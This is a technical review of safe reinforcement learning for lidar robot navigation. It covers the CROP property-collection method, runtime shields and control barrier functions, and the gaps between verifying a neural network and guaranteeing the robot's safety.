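A violation penalty needs properties, and hand-written ones leave gaps. Marchesini and colleagues filled some of these gaps by generating an extra property at each unsafe state. CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties) drops the hand-written properties and builds the whole set from the robot's own collisions. "Online" means that CROP collects properties only during training, in simulation.

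### From a collision to a property

Marzari and colleagues start from the cost signal, which is positive whenever the robot collides. CROP then takes four steps:

1. It looks up the state just before the collision and the action that the robot chose there.
2. It gives each input xᵢ of that state the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ], where ε is a small number. The new property forbids the chosen action everywhere in this box.
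3. It compares the new property with the stored ones that forbid the same action. It merges the new property with a similar one if it can, and otherwise stores it separately.
4. It estimates the violation on the stored boxes that contain the state, by random sampling as before, and uses the result as the penalty.

Suppose a robot with five beams reads 1, 0.08, 0.05, 0.08 and 1, drives forward and hits an obstacle. With ε = 0.05, the intervals are [0.95, 1], [0.03, 0.08], [0, 0.05], [0.03, 0.08] and [0.95, 1]. The hand-written five-beam property has the same lidar intervals, so here one collision is enough to produce them without an engineer. But the hand-written property allows any target, while the new property covers only target distances and headings close to those at the collision.

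Marzari says the intervals extend only downwards to exclude configurations that may be impossible. This makes sense for a beam that faces the obstacle, because a smaller reading means the obstacle is even closer, while a larger one might leave room to move. The choice is arbitrary for the target's heading, because the box covers targets slightly to one side of the original but not the other.

CROP can also find dangers that an engineer overlooks. For example, the collision queries of Amir and colleagues do not cover a flat wall. If a robot drove into one, CROP would generate a property in which all three middle beams measure short distances.

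CROP computes the violation only after an unsafe step, so the robot receives the penalty at collisions, as it would with a plain cost penalty. But the amount depends on how often the policy would repeat the action in the sampled states. It is 0.9 if the policy would do so in 90% of them and 0.1 if in 10%.

CROP empties its list of properties at the start of each episode because the list would otherwise keep growing in tasks with many collisions. The penalty therefore reflects only dangers the robot has met in the current episode.

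### Which properties are similar?

Two collisions with the same action can come from quite different situations. Marzari gives an example with two boxes in which driving forward leads to a collision:

| | Beam 1 | Beam 2 | Beam 3 | Beam 4 | Beam 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Second box | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

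A single box around both would include almost any reading from each of the first four beams, so it would forbid driving forward even with no obstacle nearby.

To prevent this, CROP treats two properties as different if at least one input meets both of these conditions:

- At least one of the two intervals lies inside ψ, a range of readings that may be dangerous. In the example, ψ is [0, 0.09].
- The gap between the two intervals is larger than a threshold β, which Marzari and colleagues set to 0.1.

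On beam 1, the second box lies inside ψ and the gap is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86, so CROP keeps the two properties separate.

The rule ignores every input on which neither box has a dangerous reading, so two boxes can count as similar even if a distant wall is at 0.3 in one and at 0.7 in the other. In one illustrated merge, the resulting box covers fifth-beam readings from 0.25 to 0.7.

### What does a merge add?

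To merge two boxes, CROP takes the smaller lower limit and the larger upper limit for each input. Consider a robot with one beam pointing ahead and one pointing sideways:

| | Ahead | Sideways | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old box | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.0080 |
| New box | 0 to 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.0025 |
| Merged box | 0 to 0.06 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.0120 |

The boxes are similar because the intervals for the beam ahead overlap and neither sideways interval is dangerous. The boxes share an area of 0.0015, so together they cover 0.009. The merged box covers 0.012, so a quarter of it, 0.003, was in neither box. In this added area, the beam ahead reads less than 0.02 and the sideways beam more than 0.65. The obstacle is closer there than anywhere in the old box, so it is reasonable to forbid the same action.

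With more inputs, the added part can make up most of the merged box. If two boxes of the same size are offset by half their width in every input, the added part is 22% of the merged box for two inputs but more than 99.9% for the 23 inputs in the CROP experiments. Almost all the random samples then come from states that no collision has shown to be dangerous. The penalty may still be useful if those states resemble the ones in the original two boxes, but the method doesn't check whether they do.

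ε-retrain, the method that restarts some episodes where the agent failed before, builds its restart areas from boxes in the same way but merges them more cautiously. Marzari requires both the lower limits and the upper limits to differ by at most β, and this applies to every input. In the example above, the upper limits for the sideways beam differ by 0.15, so with β = 0.1 ε-retrain would keep the boxes apart.

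### An error in the printed pseudocode

A literal implementation of Marzari and colleagues' pseudocode for CROP would never store a property, because the instruction to store a new one is inside a loop over the properties already stored. That list is empty at the start of every episode, so the loop never runs.

The loop also visits only stored boxes that contain the state before the collision. That state is a corner of the new box, so each of these stored boxes overlaps the new one. The gap between them is therefore zero for every input, and the similarity test always succeeds.

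The algorithm is evidently meant to compare the new property with every stored property for the same action, and to store it if none is similar. The pseudocode for ε-retrain in Marzari's thesis does store an area when it finds no similar one. The CROP experiments collected many properties, so the program used to run them must also have differed from the printed version.

### Results in an unseen arena

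Marzari and colleagues trained the 21-beam robot with four methods, ten times each, among either fixed boxes or moving cylinders. They used 10,000 samples to compute the violation. The hand-written baseline had five properties, including some for obstacles behind the robot. The table gives the averages and standard deviations in an arena that the policies had not seen in training:

| Training method | Targets reached | Cost |
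|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Cost penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Violation penalty, hand-written properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| LPPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

CROP is clearly better than the hand-written properties, which gave a cost about 47 times as high. Its advantage over the simple cost penalty is much less certain, because the difference of 0.6 is about 1.8 times its standard error and could be chance. The numbers of targets reached are also too close to tell the two methods apart.

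The mean violation reported for each method may explain why CROP and the cost penalty perform so similarly. It is 1.3 for CROP, 2.1 for the cost penalty, 79.7 for the hand-written properties and 1.8 for LPPO, in each case slightly less than the cost. If this figure is the sum of the violations at every collision, as these values suggest, the average violation per collision would be about 0.7 for CROP and 0.9 for the cost penalty. If penalties were also this high during training, CROP's would have been close to the fixed penalty of 1.

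The failure of the hand-written properties did not show up in the violation measured during training. With fixed obstacles, the sampled violation for CROP was only 0.09 percentage points lower than for the hand-written properties. Marzari and colleagues describe this as 180 fewer collisions, but the number again counts sampled choices, not crashes. Their figures for moving obstacles, 11,200 fewer collisions than with the hand-written properties and 4,000 fewer than with the cost penalty, also count sampled choices.

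CROP may have done better because many more collected properties than hand-written ones applied when the robot did something unsafe. The number that applied also tended to rise towards the end of training, which Marzari and colleagues take as a sign that CROP had found borderline cases that are hard to anticipate. They also compared the two kinds of policy on a physical Turtlebot 3 in several difficult situations, but published videos rather than collision counts.

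### The formal check

Marzari and colleagues then used formal verification to measure how often the finished policies violate five hand-written properties, which cover forward, left, right and the two forward diagonals. The printed values, such as 0.33, are almost certainly fractions, like those of Marchesini and colleagues, although the caption calls them percentages. The averages are then as follows:

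| Training method | Moving obstacles | Fixed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| CROP | 33% | 35% |
| Violation penalty, hand-written properties | 37% | 38% |
| LPPO | 41% | 44% |
| Cost penalty | 43% | 52% |

CROP has the lowest average rate in both arenas, even though it was trained without these properties and the next-best method was trained with hand-written ones. That method has lower rates for left and right in both arenas, so CROP's lead comes from the other three properties. Several of these differences are smaller than the standard deviations between runs.

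Even the CROP policies choose a forbidden action in about a third of the region, yet they seldom collide. This is consistent with CROP's focus on situations the robot has actually reached, which are only a small part of what the wide hand-written properties cover.

### The 2025 journal paper

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) combines CROP with the sampled violation estimate and adds a probabilistic guarantee for that estimate. It also reports tests of the approach on standard benchmarks outside navigation. The details are in Marzari's doctoral thesis, which incorporates this work.

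The guarantee gives the number of random inputs, m, needed to estimate the violation rate of one box to within θ, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ (3/θ²) · ln(2/δ)

The formula gives about 6,358 samples for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. It comes from a Chernoff bound, which limits how much a count of random events is likely to differ from its average. Hoeffding's inequality replaces the factor 3 with ½, so about 1,060 samples are enough, and also covers violation rates smaller than θ, where the form of the Chernoff bound that Marzari uses does not apply.

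With the 10,000 samples used in training, the error is at most 4 percentage points by Marzari's formula and 1.6 by Hoeffding's inequality, again with 99% confidence. That is accurate enough for a penalty, but it would be a poor safety check, because an estimate of zero would be within either margin even if the true violation rate were 1%. The guarantee also applies to only one box and one version of the policy, and the next training update changes the policy.

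Marzari acknowledges that very rare violations could require an exponential number of samples, and that it remains unclear how to guarantee safety during training without a model of the environment. Marzari therefore recommends formally verifying the finished policy before deployment.

#### Hand-written and collected properties together

Another experiment compares three sources of properties in the arena with fixed obstacles. One policy used only CROP, another used 15 hand-written properties, and a third used those 15 plus one generated property per collision, as Marchesini and colleagues had done. The CROP-only policy reached the most targets and ended with the fewest collisions.

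The third policy had the hand-written properties but lacked CROP's list and merging step, so this result doesn't show that the hand-written properties did harm. Testing CROP with the hand-written properties added would have separated the two effects.

#### More baselines

The new work adds two baselines for the navigation task. RCPO multiplies the cost by an automatically adjusted weight and subtracts the result from the reward. P3O (Penalized PPO) applies a penalty that depends on how far the estimated cost exceeds its limit.

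CROP was slower than the others to reduce collisions, because it has to experience different kinds of collision before it has properties for them. By the end, Marzari notes, all the methods had a similar average cost among fixed obstacles, but CROP reached more targets. The table shows how far its sampled violation was below that of each baseline, in percentage points:

| Baseline | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
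|---|---|---|
| Cost penalty | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| RCPO | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| LPPO | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| P3O | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Marzari again converts these differences into collisions, for example 4.5 points into 1,350, although the average costs among fixed obstacles were similar.

Training took at most 30% longer with property collection and checking than with plain PPO. The baselines that train an extra network to predict costs had a similar overhead.

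In the unseen arena, CROP reached 8.8 targets with a cost of 1.8, better than both P3O (6.3 targets, cost 2.3) and RCPO (4.9 targets, cost 2.1). The figures for CROP, LPPO and the cost penalty are identical to those from 2023, even though Marzari describes a robot with 22 beams instead of 21, so they don't independently replicate the first experiment. The comparison leaves out the hand-written properties, which had a cost of 84.9.

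#### A formal check with tighter boxes

For the formal check, Marzari used what CROP had collected to narrow the boxes of three hand-written properties. The table gives the violation rates for the best policy from each method:

| Training method | Fixed: forward | Fixed: right | Fixed: left | Fixed: average | Moving: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.12% | 1.81% | 0.10% | 1.01% | 0.03% |
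| LPPO | 1.83% | 0.50% | 0.90% | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| P3O | 1.26% | 0.67% | 1.40% | 1.10% | 0.08% |
| RCPO | 1.70% | 0.82% | 0.89% | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| Cost penalty | 2.10% | 6.00% | 0.70% | 2.93% | 0.10% |

These rates are far below those from 2023, which Marzari attributes to the narrower boxes. For the forward property with fixed obstacles, CROP's rate fell from 26% to 1.12%. Part of this drop may be because the earlier figure is an average over training runs, while the new one describes a single selected policy. Even so, violation rates from different papers are comparable only if the boxes are the same.

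CROP has the lowest average violation rate in both arenas, but with fixed obstacles it leads LPPO by only 0.07 percentage points, which is far too small a gap to rank the methods from one policy each. LPPO, P3O and RCPO all have lower rates than CROP for right turns. Marzari found that LPPO achieved this by staying in place, which lowers the violation rate but does not bring the robot closer to its target. The boxes may also favour CROP, because the properties it collected helped to define them.

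In tests on a physical Turtlebot 3, the LPPO policy tended to take the shortest route to the target when the path ahead looked clear, and it often hit the corners of obstacles. The CROP policy took longer routes around them. As in 2023, the evidence consists of videos without a count of runs.

The benchmarks outside navigation are a rolling ball, a car and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. CROP achieved the best balance between reward and cost in all three, while LPPO had trouble keeping the cost below its limit in some. This suggests CROP does not depend on lidar readings, though it still needs a suitable definition of danger for each task.

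### What CROP still needs from people

With CROP, nobody has to list dangerous situations, but someone who knows the task still has to define the cost signal and choose ε, β and the dangerous range ψ. Choosing ψ is similar to deciding how close is too close in a hand-written property, but a poor choice matters less because ψ only affects which boxes CROP merges.

The method also assumes that states near a collision are dangerous for the same reason. In describing ε-retrain, Marzari notes that this assumption can fail in highly non-linear systems such as power grids, where a small change in one quantity may have a large effect. For a power network, the thesis therefore sets ε to zero and stores only the exact state in which the violation occurred.

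Blaming the last action can also be wrong. A robot that approaches a wall too fast may reach a point where every action leads to a collision. CROP then forbids whichever action the robot chose last, although the mistake came several steps earlier. The stored property therefore describes the wrong decision, but the penalty can still discourage the earlier steps because PPO accounts for later rewards.

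Moving obstacles cause a similar problem. One of the robot's six actions is to stand still. If a cylinder drives into the waiting robot, CROP creates a property that forbids standing still in that situation. The lidar readings contain no speeds, so the property also forbids standing still when an obstacle at the same distance is moving away and waiting is safe.

CROP, as described, empties its list of properties at every episode, so it doesn't leave a list for checking the finished policy. This is a missed opportunity, because the collected boxes would naturally supplement the hand-written ones. ε-retrain could provide such a list, since it keeps its areas throughout training. A journal version of ε-retrain, which Marzari announced as accepted in April 2026, extends it to algorithms that learn action values, such as DDQN.

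### Collecting properties after deployment

A deployed robot will meet situations that the simulator never produced, so it would be useful to keep collecting properties after deployment. The work that follows CROP does not do this. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for collected properties during training, as a source of penalties and as places to restart. Once in operation, the paper's aquatic drone relies on unsafe regions that a program identified in advance.

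*SMARLA* (2025) presents a monitor that predicts, while the agent is running, whether the current run will end in a safety violation. It can do this about halfway through the run with few false alarms, which leaves time to trigger a safety mechanism. But the monitor outputs the probability of a violation in that run, not a new property that a verifier could check.

Applying CROP directly to a deployed robot would require a real collision for every new property. A cost signal that also responds to near misses would reduce the damage. But adding a property does not change the network, so the operator would still have to retrain and reverify the policy, or add a component that overrides the forbidden action.

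Sensor faults would also cause CROP to create wrong properties. If the robot drives into a glass door that its lidar cannot detect, the readings before the collision show open space, and CROP would create a property that forbids driving forward when the way ahead is clear. This cannot happen in a simulator with perfect sensors, but on a real robot someone would have to check each collected property before relying on it.

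## What can protect the robot where a property fails?

Almost no trained policy satisfies its properties everywhere, even after training with violation penalties or CROP. An engineer who has to use one with known violations can add a component that checks each action while the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones. The simplest version needs only the verifier's list of unsafe inputs. More complex versions use a rule about sequences of actions or a model of how the robot moves.

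### Looking up the current input

ProVe returns the violation rate and the boxes in which the policy breaks the property. Corsi and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the robot could store these boxes and check whether each new input lies in one. If it does, the controller can block the action before the robot moves.

The search has to finish before the next decision. The robot arm takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2°, and searching the whole list always took less time than that at the low violation rates of the arm's policies. At a violation rate of about 12%, a full search took about 1.02 seconds, so the arm would have had to wait. In that time, a wheeled robot driving at 0.2 metres per second would travel about 20 cm. ProVe finds the boxes by repeated halving, so storing the cuts as a tree would probably solve this problem, because the program could follow one branch to the current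 input instead of searching the whole list.

If a property forbids a single discrete action, the robot doesn't need a list. It already runs the network, so it can check whether the network's output is the forbidden action and whether the readings satisfy the precondition. The list is useful when the run-time check takes a lot of computation, or when the operator wants to know in advance where the policy will need correcting.

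Neither check determines what the robot should do instead. The robot could take the action with the next-highest score, but that action might break another property or lead into a dead end.

### From a rule to a shield

A shield replaces unsafe actions, taking into account what can happen afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method for building one automatically from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on the policy's internals, so the same shield can protect several policies.

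Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give the example of a robot that must never turn left twice in a row:

□(left → ○¬left)

Here □ means "at every step", ○ means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". If the robot has just turned left and the policy chooses left again, the shield could substitute a right turn. A property of a single decision cannot express this rule, because whether a left turn is allowed depends on the robot's previous action.

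Rules for robots also involve numbers, such as distances. In another of their examples, the environment supplies a whole number x and the system answers with a whole number y:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x.

Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the policy outputs y = 11 when x is 10. Here y must be above 9 and at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. If the first rule required the next y to be above 10, no value would satisfy both rules and no shield could exist. A rule is realizable if the system can always satisfy it, whatever the environment does.

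To build the shield, Rodríguez and colleagues replace every numerical comparison with a true-or-false variable and add constraints that exclude impossible combinations. Existing software can then work out the allowed responses, which a last step translates back into numbers.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and describes the calculation behind a shield as a game between the robot and its environment. The calculation starts with a list of unsafe states, such as collisions. It adds every state from which the environment can force the robot into a listed state, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot out of the listed states.

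This calculation would keep the braking robot from hitting the wall. Being 0.3 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second is a state on the list, so a shield would make the robot start braking half a metre from the wall.

The shield can act after the policy or before it. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. A pre-shield supplies the set of safe actions, and the policy picks the one it scores highest. Könighofer and colleagues note that PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept such a set, which makes pre-shields easy to add to them.

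### Running the shield only where the policy may fail

Checking every decision against a complicated rule is slow, and most of the checks change nothing. In their work on verification-guided shielding, Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find the regions where the shield can stay off:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method that lists safe boxes, splits the input space into boxes that appear safe and boxes that may contain violations.
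2. A sound verifier tries to prove each apparently safe box. Boxes without a proof join the potentially unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program combines the potentially unsafe boxes into a more compact description that the robot can search quickly.
4. While the robot runs, the shield is active only when the current input lies in one of these regions.

The clustered regions may include some safe inputs. This costs time but not safety, because the shield leaves safe actions unchanged.

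Corsi and colleagues tested the method in a simple simulated navigation task, the particle world, and in mapless navigation. Verification found violations in all five policies that had completed 100 trials without a collision, so none of them could do without a shield. The table shows how many times the shield multiplied the running time:

| Task | Shield always on | Shield guided by verification |
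|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 31 to 40 | 13 to 22 |
| Mapless navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 | 1.5 to 3.6 |

Even a 22-fold slowdown may be acceptable for a small network. If the network alone took 0.1 milliseconds, the shielded version would still make about 450 decisions per second. Reducing the slowdown matters more when the rule is complicated or the robot's processor is slow.

For mapless navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs in step 2. The only evidence that the "safe" boxes are safe therefore comes from ε-ProVe's samples, and a small share of each box may contain violations. The shield is off there, so the guarantee for this task is only probabilistic. Leaving the shield on everywhere would cover these violations but increase the running time.

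*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies the same approach to robots in which a large model interprets the task and a small, verifiable network chooses the action. The certified share in the table is the fraction of the small network's input space that ε-ProVe listed as safe.

| Simulated task | Certified share | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
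|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, pretrained model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

The shield reduced safety violations from between 1.3% and 2.7% to zero in all three tasks. But success fell by 12 percentage points in the task with the largest certified share, so a shield can still reduce success substantially when much of the input space is certified. The reduction also depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified part of the input space and what the shield makes it do there.

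The paper also proves a limit on how much return the shield can cost:

loss ≤ T · d · μ · R

Here T is the number of steps, d is the highest density of visited inputs relative to a uniform distribution, μ is the uncertified share and R is the highest possible return. For the indoor task with the pretrained model, T is up to 500 and μ is 0.088. Since d is at least 1, the limit on the loss over a full-length run is at least 44 times the highest possible return. This limit is correct but far too loose to predict the effect on a robot.

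### Barrier functions

A shield for discrete actions either accepts an action or replaces it. If a policy outputs a speed and a turning rate, a control barrier function can adjust them gradually. It assigns each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its border and negative outside. From every state in the set, the robot must have an action for which

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces αh with a function that increases with h and is zero at h = 0.) The condition lets the robot approach the border, but ever more slowly, and at the border itself h may not fall any further.

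Suppose a robot drives straight towards an obstacle r metres away and must stay at least 0.2 metres from it. With h = r² − 0.2² and α = 1 per second, the condition limits its speed to (r² − 0.04)/(2r) metres per second. The limit is 0.48 metres per second at 1 metre from the obstacle, 0.21 at 0.5 metres, 0.08 at 0.3 metres and zero at 0.2 metres. A robot with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second would have to slow down only within 0.48 metres of the obstacle.

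To correct an action, software searches for the smallest change to the speed and turning rate that satisfies the condition. This search is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly at every step. If the policy's action already satisfies the condition, the change is zero.

### A barrier built from unsafe regions

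In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues use verification to help place the barrier. As in CROP, they record the states and actions that lead to collisions during training. After training, they write a property for the neighbourhood of each recorded state and use ε-ProVe to list the unsafe regions inside it. They remove these regions from the safe set and use the regions' centres and the sensor's precision to set the distance the robot must keep from obstacles.

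Tests of the barrier used a simulated Turtlebot 3 among fixed obstacles and an aquatic drone subject to drift and sensor noise. The policies came from plain PPO, PPO with a collision penalty, and LPPO with a cost threshold of zero. All three methods still produced collisions at the end of training. With the barrier, none of the policies collided in 100 runs, and all reached the target more often.

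On a physical Turtlebot 3, the team used the three best LPPO policies and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Controller | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| LPPO | 72.7% | 24.9% |
| LPPO with barrier | 100% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, though the sample is small. Even if each policy made ten runs, 30 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of almost 10%.

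The increase in success is more surprising, since a safety layer normally restricts the robot. Marzari and colleagues explain that the policies sometimes left the robot stuck, even in open space, and that the corrections helped it move again. They add that the layer does not add navigation skill, so a policy that cannot guide the robot to the target will still fail.

The experiments compare each policy with and without the barrier, but they don't test a simpler barrier that keeps the robot at least a fixed distance from every obstacle the lidar detects. Such a barrier might also have prevented the collisions, so it is unclear how much the verified regions contributed.

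The printed formulas also do not support a guarantee. They set the required distance to the larger of a fixed threshold and the squared distance between the robot and the centre of an unsafe area. If an obstacle and the centre of the area were both 2 metres away, the required distance would be 4 metres and the robot would count as unsafe. The program used in the experiments presumably calculated something else. The argument for the safe set concerns only the set's shape and does not show that the robot has a suitable action from every state in the set, which the definition of a barrier function requires.

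*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) describes another way to place a barrier, in which the filter derives its constraints from a map the drone builds as it explores. The filter works with any navigation policy, and the drone touched no obstacles in several indoor flights. However, the method assumes the robot can immediately move in any direction, whereas a Turtlebot has to turn first.

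### When the model or the rule is wrong

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model. If the model omits wheel slip, for example, the shield may brake the robot too late on a wet floor.

They reply that the model can be much simpler than the real environment because it needs only the features that affect safety. A model for a delivery drone can leave out the temperature and the destination, and current methods can handle models with billions of states. Obtaining the model is still a problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one from the agent's experience and keeps updating the shield. But safety and exploration conflict, because the agent must sometimes try actions outside the shield's current limits to collect the data.

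A worst-case model can also make every action look unsafe, since an extreme gust of wind or maneuver by another vehicle is always possible. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the robot could afterwards keep the risk of an accident below a threshold for a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

But the threshold does not limit the risk of the whole journey. In an example from the review, an agent makes four decisions, each between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 10%. With a threshold of 10%, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risk four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracks past risks would avoid this, but Könighofer and colleagues say that such shields are harder to compute and tend to be too restrictive.

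The rule can be wrong even when the model is right. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with an agent that moves along a line and must never go below zero. Its deliberately simplified rule forbids steps below −1 when the position x is below 1. But an agent at 0.5 could take a step of −0.9 and end at −0.4 without breaking the rule. The requirement should be x + a ≥ 0, where a is the step. A shield enforces the rule as written, so the rule needs as much checking as a property for a verifier.

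Rules that are each correct can also conflict, as the wide properties do in a dead end. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that a safe action exists for every input the rules cover. They call a shield that passes this check a "proper shield". Their method handles continuous speeds and turning rates, and it returns the safe action closest to the policy's choice. They applied it to a mapless navigation policy that, without a shield, reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. They report that the shield made the policy safe without reducing its success. The proof assumes that the part of the robot's motion that matters for safety is known and deterministic.

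### When a safe action is a poor one

The safe action closest to the one the policy selects may not be good for the task. If the policy selects a forward motion to get past an obstacle, stopping may be the smallest correction, even though a sharp turn would bring the robot to its target.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safety filter need not reduce performance if the policy trains with it. They assume a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest set of states where the robot can stay safe forever. This filter leaves every safe action available and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The best policy with the filter therefore earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

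The tests used a simulated car on two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop. It prevented all violations during training, and the trained policies earned at least as much reward as those from two other training methods. The simulator could predict the result of each action because the arena's layout was fixed, but a mapless robot in a new building has no such simulator.

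The theorem does not cover a filter that an engineer adds to a finished policy. A policy that has never trained with the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, and the robot may oscillate as the filter keeps replacing it. For example, suppose the small Turtlebot policy chooses forward, the shield substitutes a left turn, and the policy then chooses right. Neither the policy nor a simple shield has memory, so the two turns repeat forever. The policy alone could have passed the check for alternating loops, because it never chose the left turn.

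The physical trials by Corsi, Kim and Fox suggest that avoiding a collision often does not get the robot to its goal. In 18 runs of a mapless task, the shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8% to zero, but the success rate stayed at 61.1%. The share of runs with neither a collision nor a success therefore rose from 11% to 39%.

A pure safety shield cannot guarantee that the robot eventually arrives, because however long the robot has taken, it could still arrive later. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a shield can at least keep the robot out of states from which arrival is impossible, for example by not letting it drain its battery. Kim and colleagues add a rule that forbids the robot from returning to the same region within a set number of steps. This rule would break short loops, but it requires storing recent positions and could stop the robot from backing out of a dead end.

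Könighofer and colleagues also show that allowing a little risk can help. In their simulation, a drone delivers packages between buildings while wind sometimes pushes it off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. With risk thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone flew between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. It learned faster and received more reward than it did without a shield.

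Most shields still run in simulated worlds. According to the review, researchers first applied them to computer games and only recently to robots and autonomous driving. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tools that generate a model of a grid world, compute the risk of every action in every state and block the risky actions during training. A lidar robot in an unknown building has no ready list of states, so its engineers still have to write the rules and the motion model. They should also repeat the loop checks on the policy and the shield together, adding the shield's replacement actions to every copy of the network in the query.

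## What does a proof about the network leave unproved about the robot?

An UNSAT answer means that no input in the specified region makes the network violate the property. This ensures the robot's safety only if the inputs describe its surroundings well enough and the robot runs the same computation that the verifier checked. Many current robots also use networks far too large to verify.

### Readings that no real room produces

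A box precondition lets every beam vary independently, so a verifier may return SAT because of a scan that the robot could never receive. The number of such scans in a box depends on the beam spacing. The robot used by Amir and colleagues has seven beams 30° apart, so every combination of distances is physically possible, because someone could stand a thin post at the end of each beam. Their assumption that any sensor reading can occur is therefore true for this robot, although few rooms have obstacles arranged that way. An engineer who doubts a counterexample can set up the obstacles and watch what the robot does.

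By contrast, for a dense lidar with 1,080 beams a third of a degree apart, the input box includes scans in which neighbouring beams alternate between 0.2 metres and 1 metre. Only a row of posts at most 2 mm wide would produce such a scan, yet a verifier treats it the same as a scan of a plain wall.

Some boxes also include readings that would place an obstacle inside the robot. The wide property of Marchesini and colleagues starts at zero, although the Turtlebot's body rules out readings below 13.5 cm. If the property's upper limit of 0.05 stands for 17.5 cm, 77% of the box lies in this impossible range, so a violation rate for the whole box depends mostly on situations that cannot occur in a real room. The robot could receive such readings in a simulator that let it drive through obstacles.

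Sun and colleagues avoid impossible scans by computing every reading from the robot's position, but this requires a map. Without one, an engineer can still add constraints that link the beams. If three neighbouring beams 30° apart hit the same flat wall, their readings satisfy

1/left + 1/right = 1.73/middle

This constraint is linear if the network receives reciprocals of distances. The policy in *Beyond Visibility Limits* (2025) receives a similar input, 1/(d − β), where d is a distance and β is an offset. This input magnifies differences between short distances. But a proof that assumes flat walls does not cover a chair leg, so each constraint added to exclude impossible scans may also exclude real ones.

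### Obstacles between the beams

The opposite error is more dangerous. A policy can satisfy all its collision properties and still drive into an obstacle that no beam touches.

Suppose the Turtlebot with beams 30° apart drives straight towards a post 1 cm thick, whose centre is 3 cm to the left of the robot's centre line. The robot's front edge is about 7 cm ahead of the lidar. The table shows how far the two nearest beams pass from the post's surface:

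| Post's distance ahead of the lidar | Gap to the middle beam | Gap to the beam 30° left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 2.5 cm | 11.9 cm |
| 20 cm | 2.5 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 10 cm | 2.5 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 7.4 cm (contact) | 2.5 cm | 0.6 cm |

The robot hits the post while every beam still indicates open space. None of the three collision properties applies, because each requires a short reading from one beam. This happens for about a third of the positions at which a robot driving straight would hit such a post. A post further from the centre line crosses the left beam during only 2 cm of travel, but the robot reads its sensors once every 5 cm, so it may fail to detect that post too.

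The usual remedy is to use all the beams but give the network only the shortest reading in each sector. *Reinforced Imitation* (2018) reduces 1,080 readings to 36 this way, on the grounds that taking the minimum preserves safety, although it may lose details of the surroundings. The reduction also made the network less likely to overfit to the shapes of the training obstacles. *Beyond Visibility Limits* uses 30 sectors, and *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) uses six, each 60° wide. Sector minima therefore suit networks as small as the Turtlebot's.

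With one beam per degree, at least one beam hits a 1 cm post anywhere within 57 cm. In the example above, the reading for a 30° front sector would be about 30 cm when the post is 30 cm ahead, so the policy would have time to turn. The loop checks would still work, because a 30° turn on the spot shifts the sector minima by one place, just as it shifts single beams. However, the network would not receive the obstacle's position within the sector, which may make it too cautious in narrow gaps.

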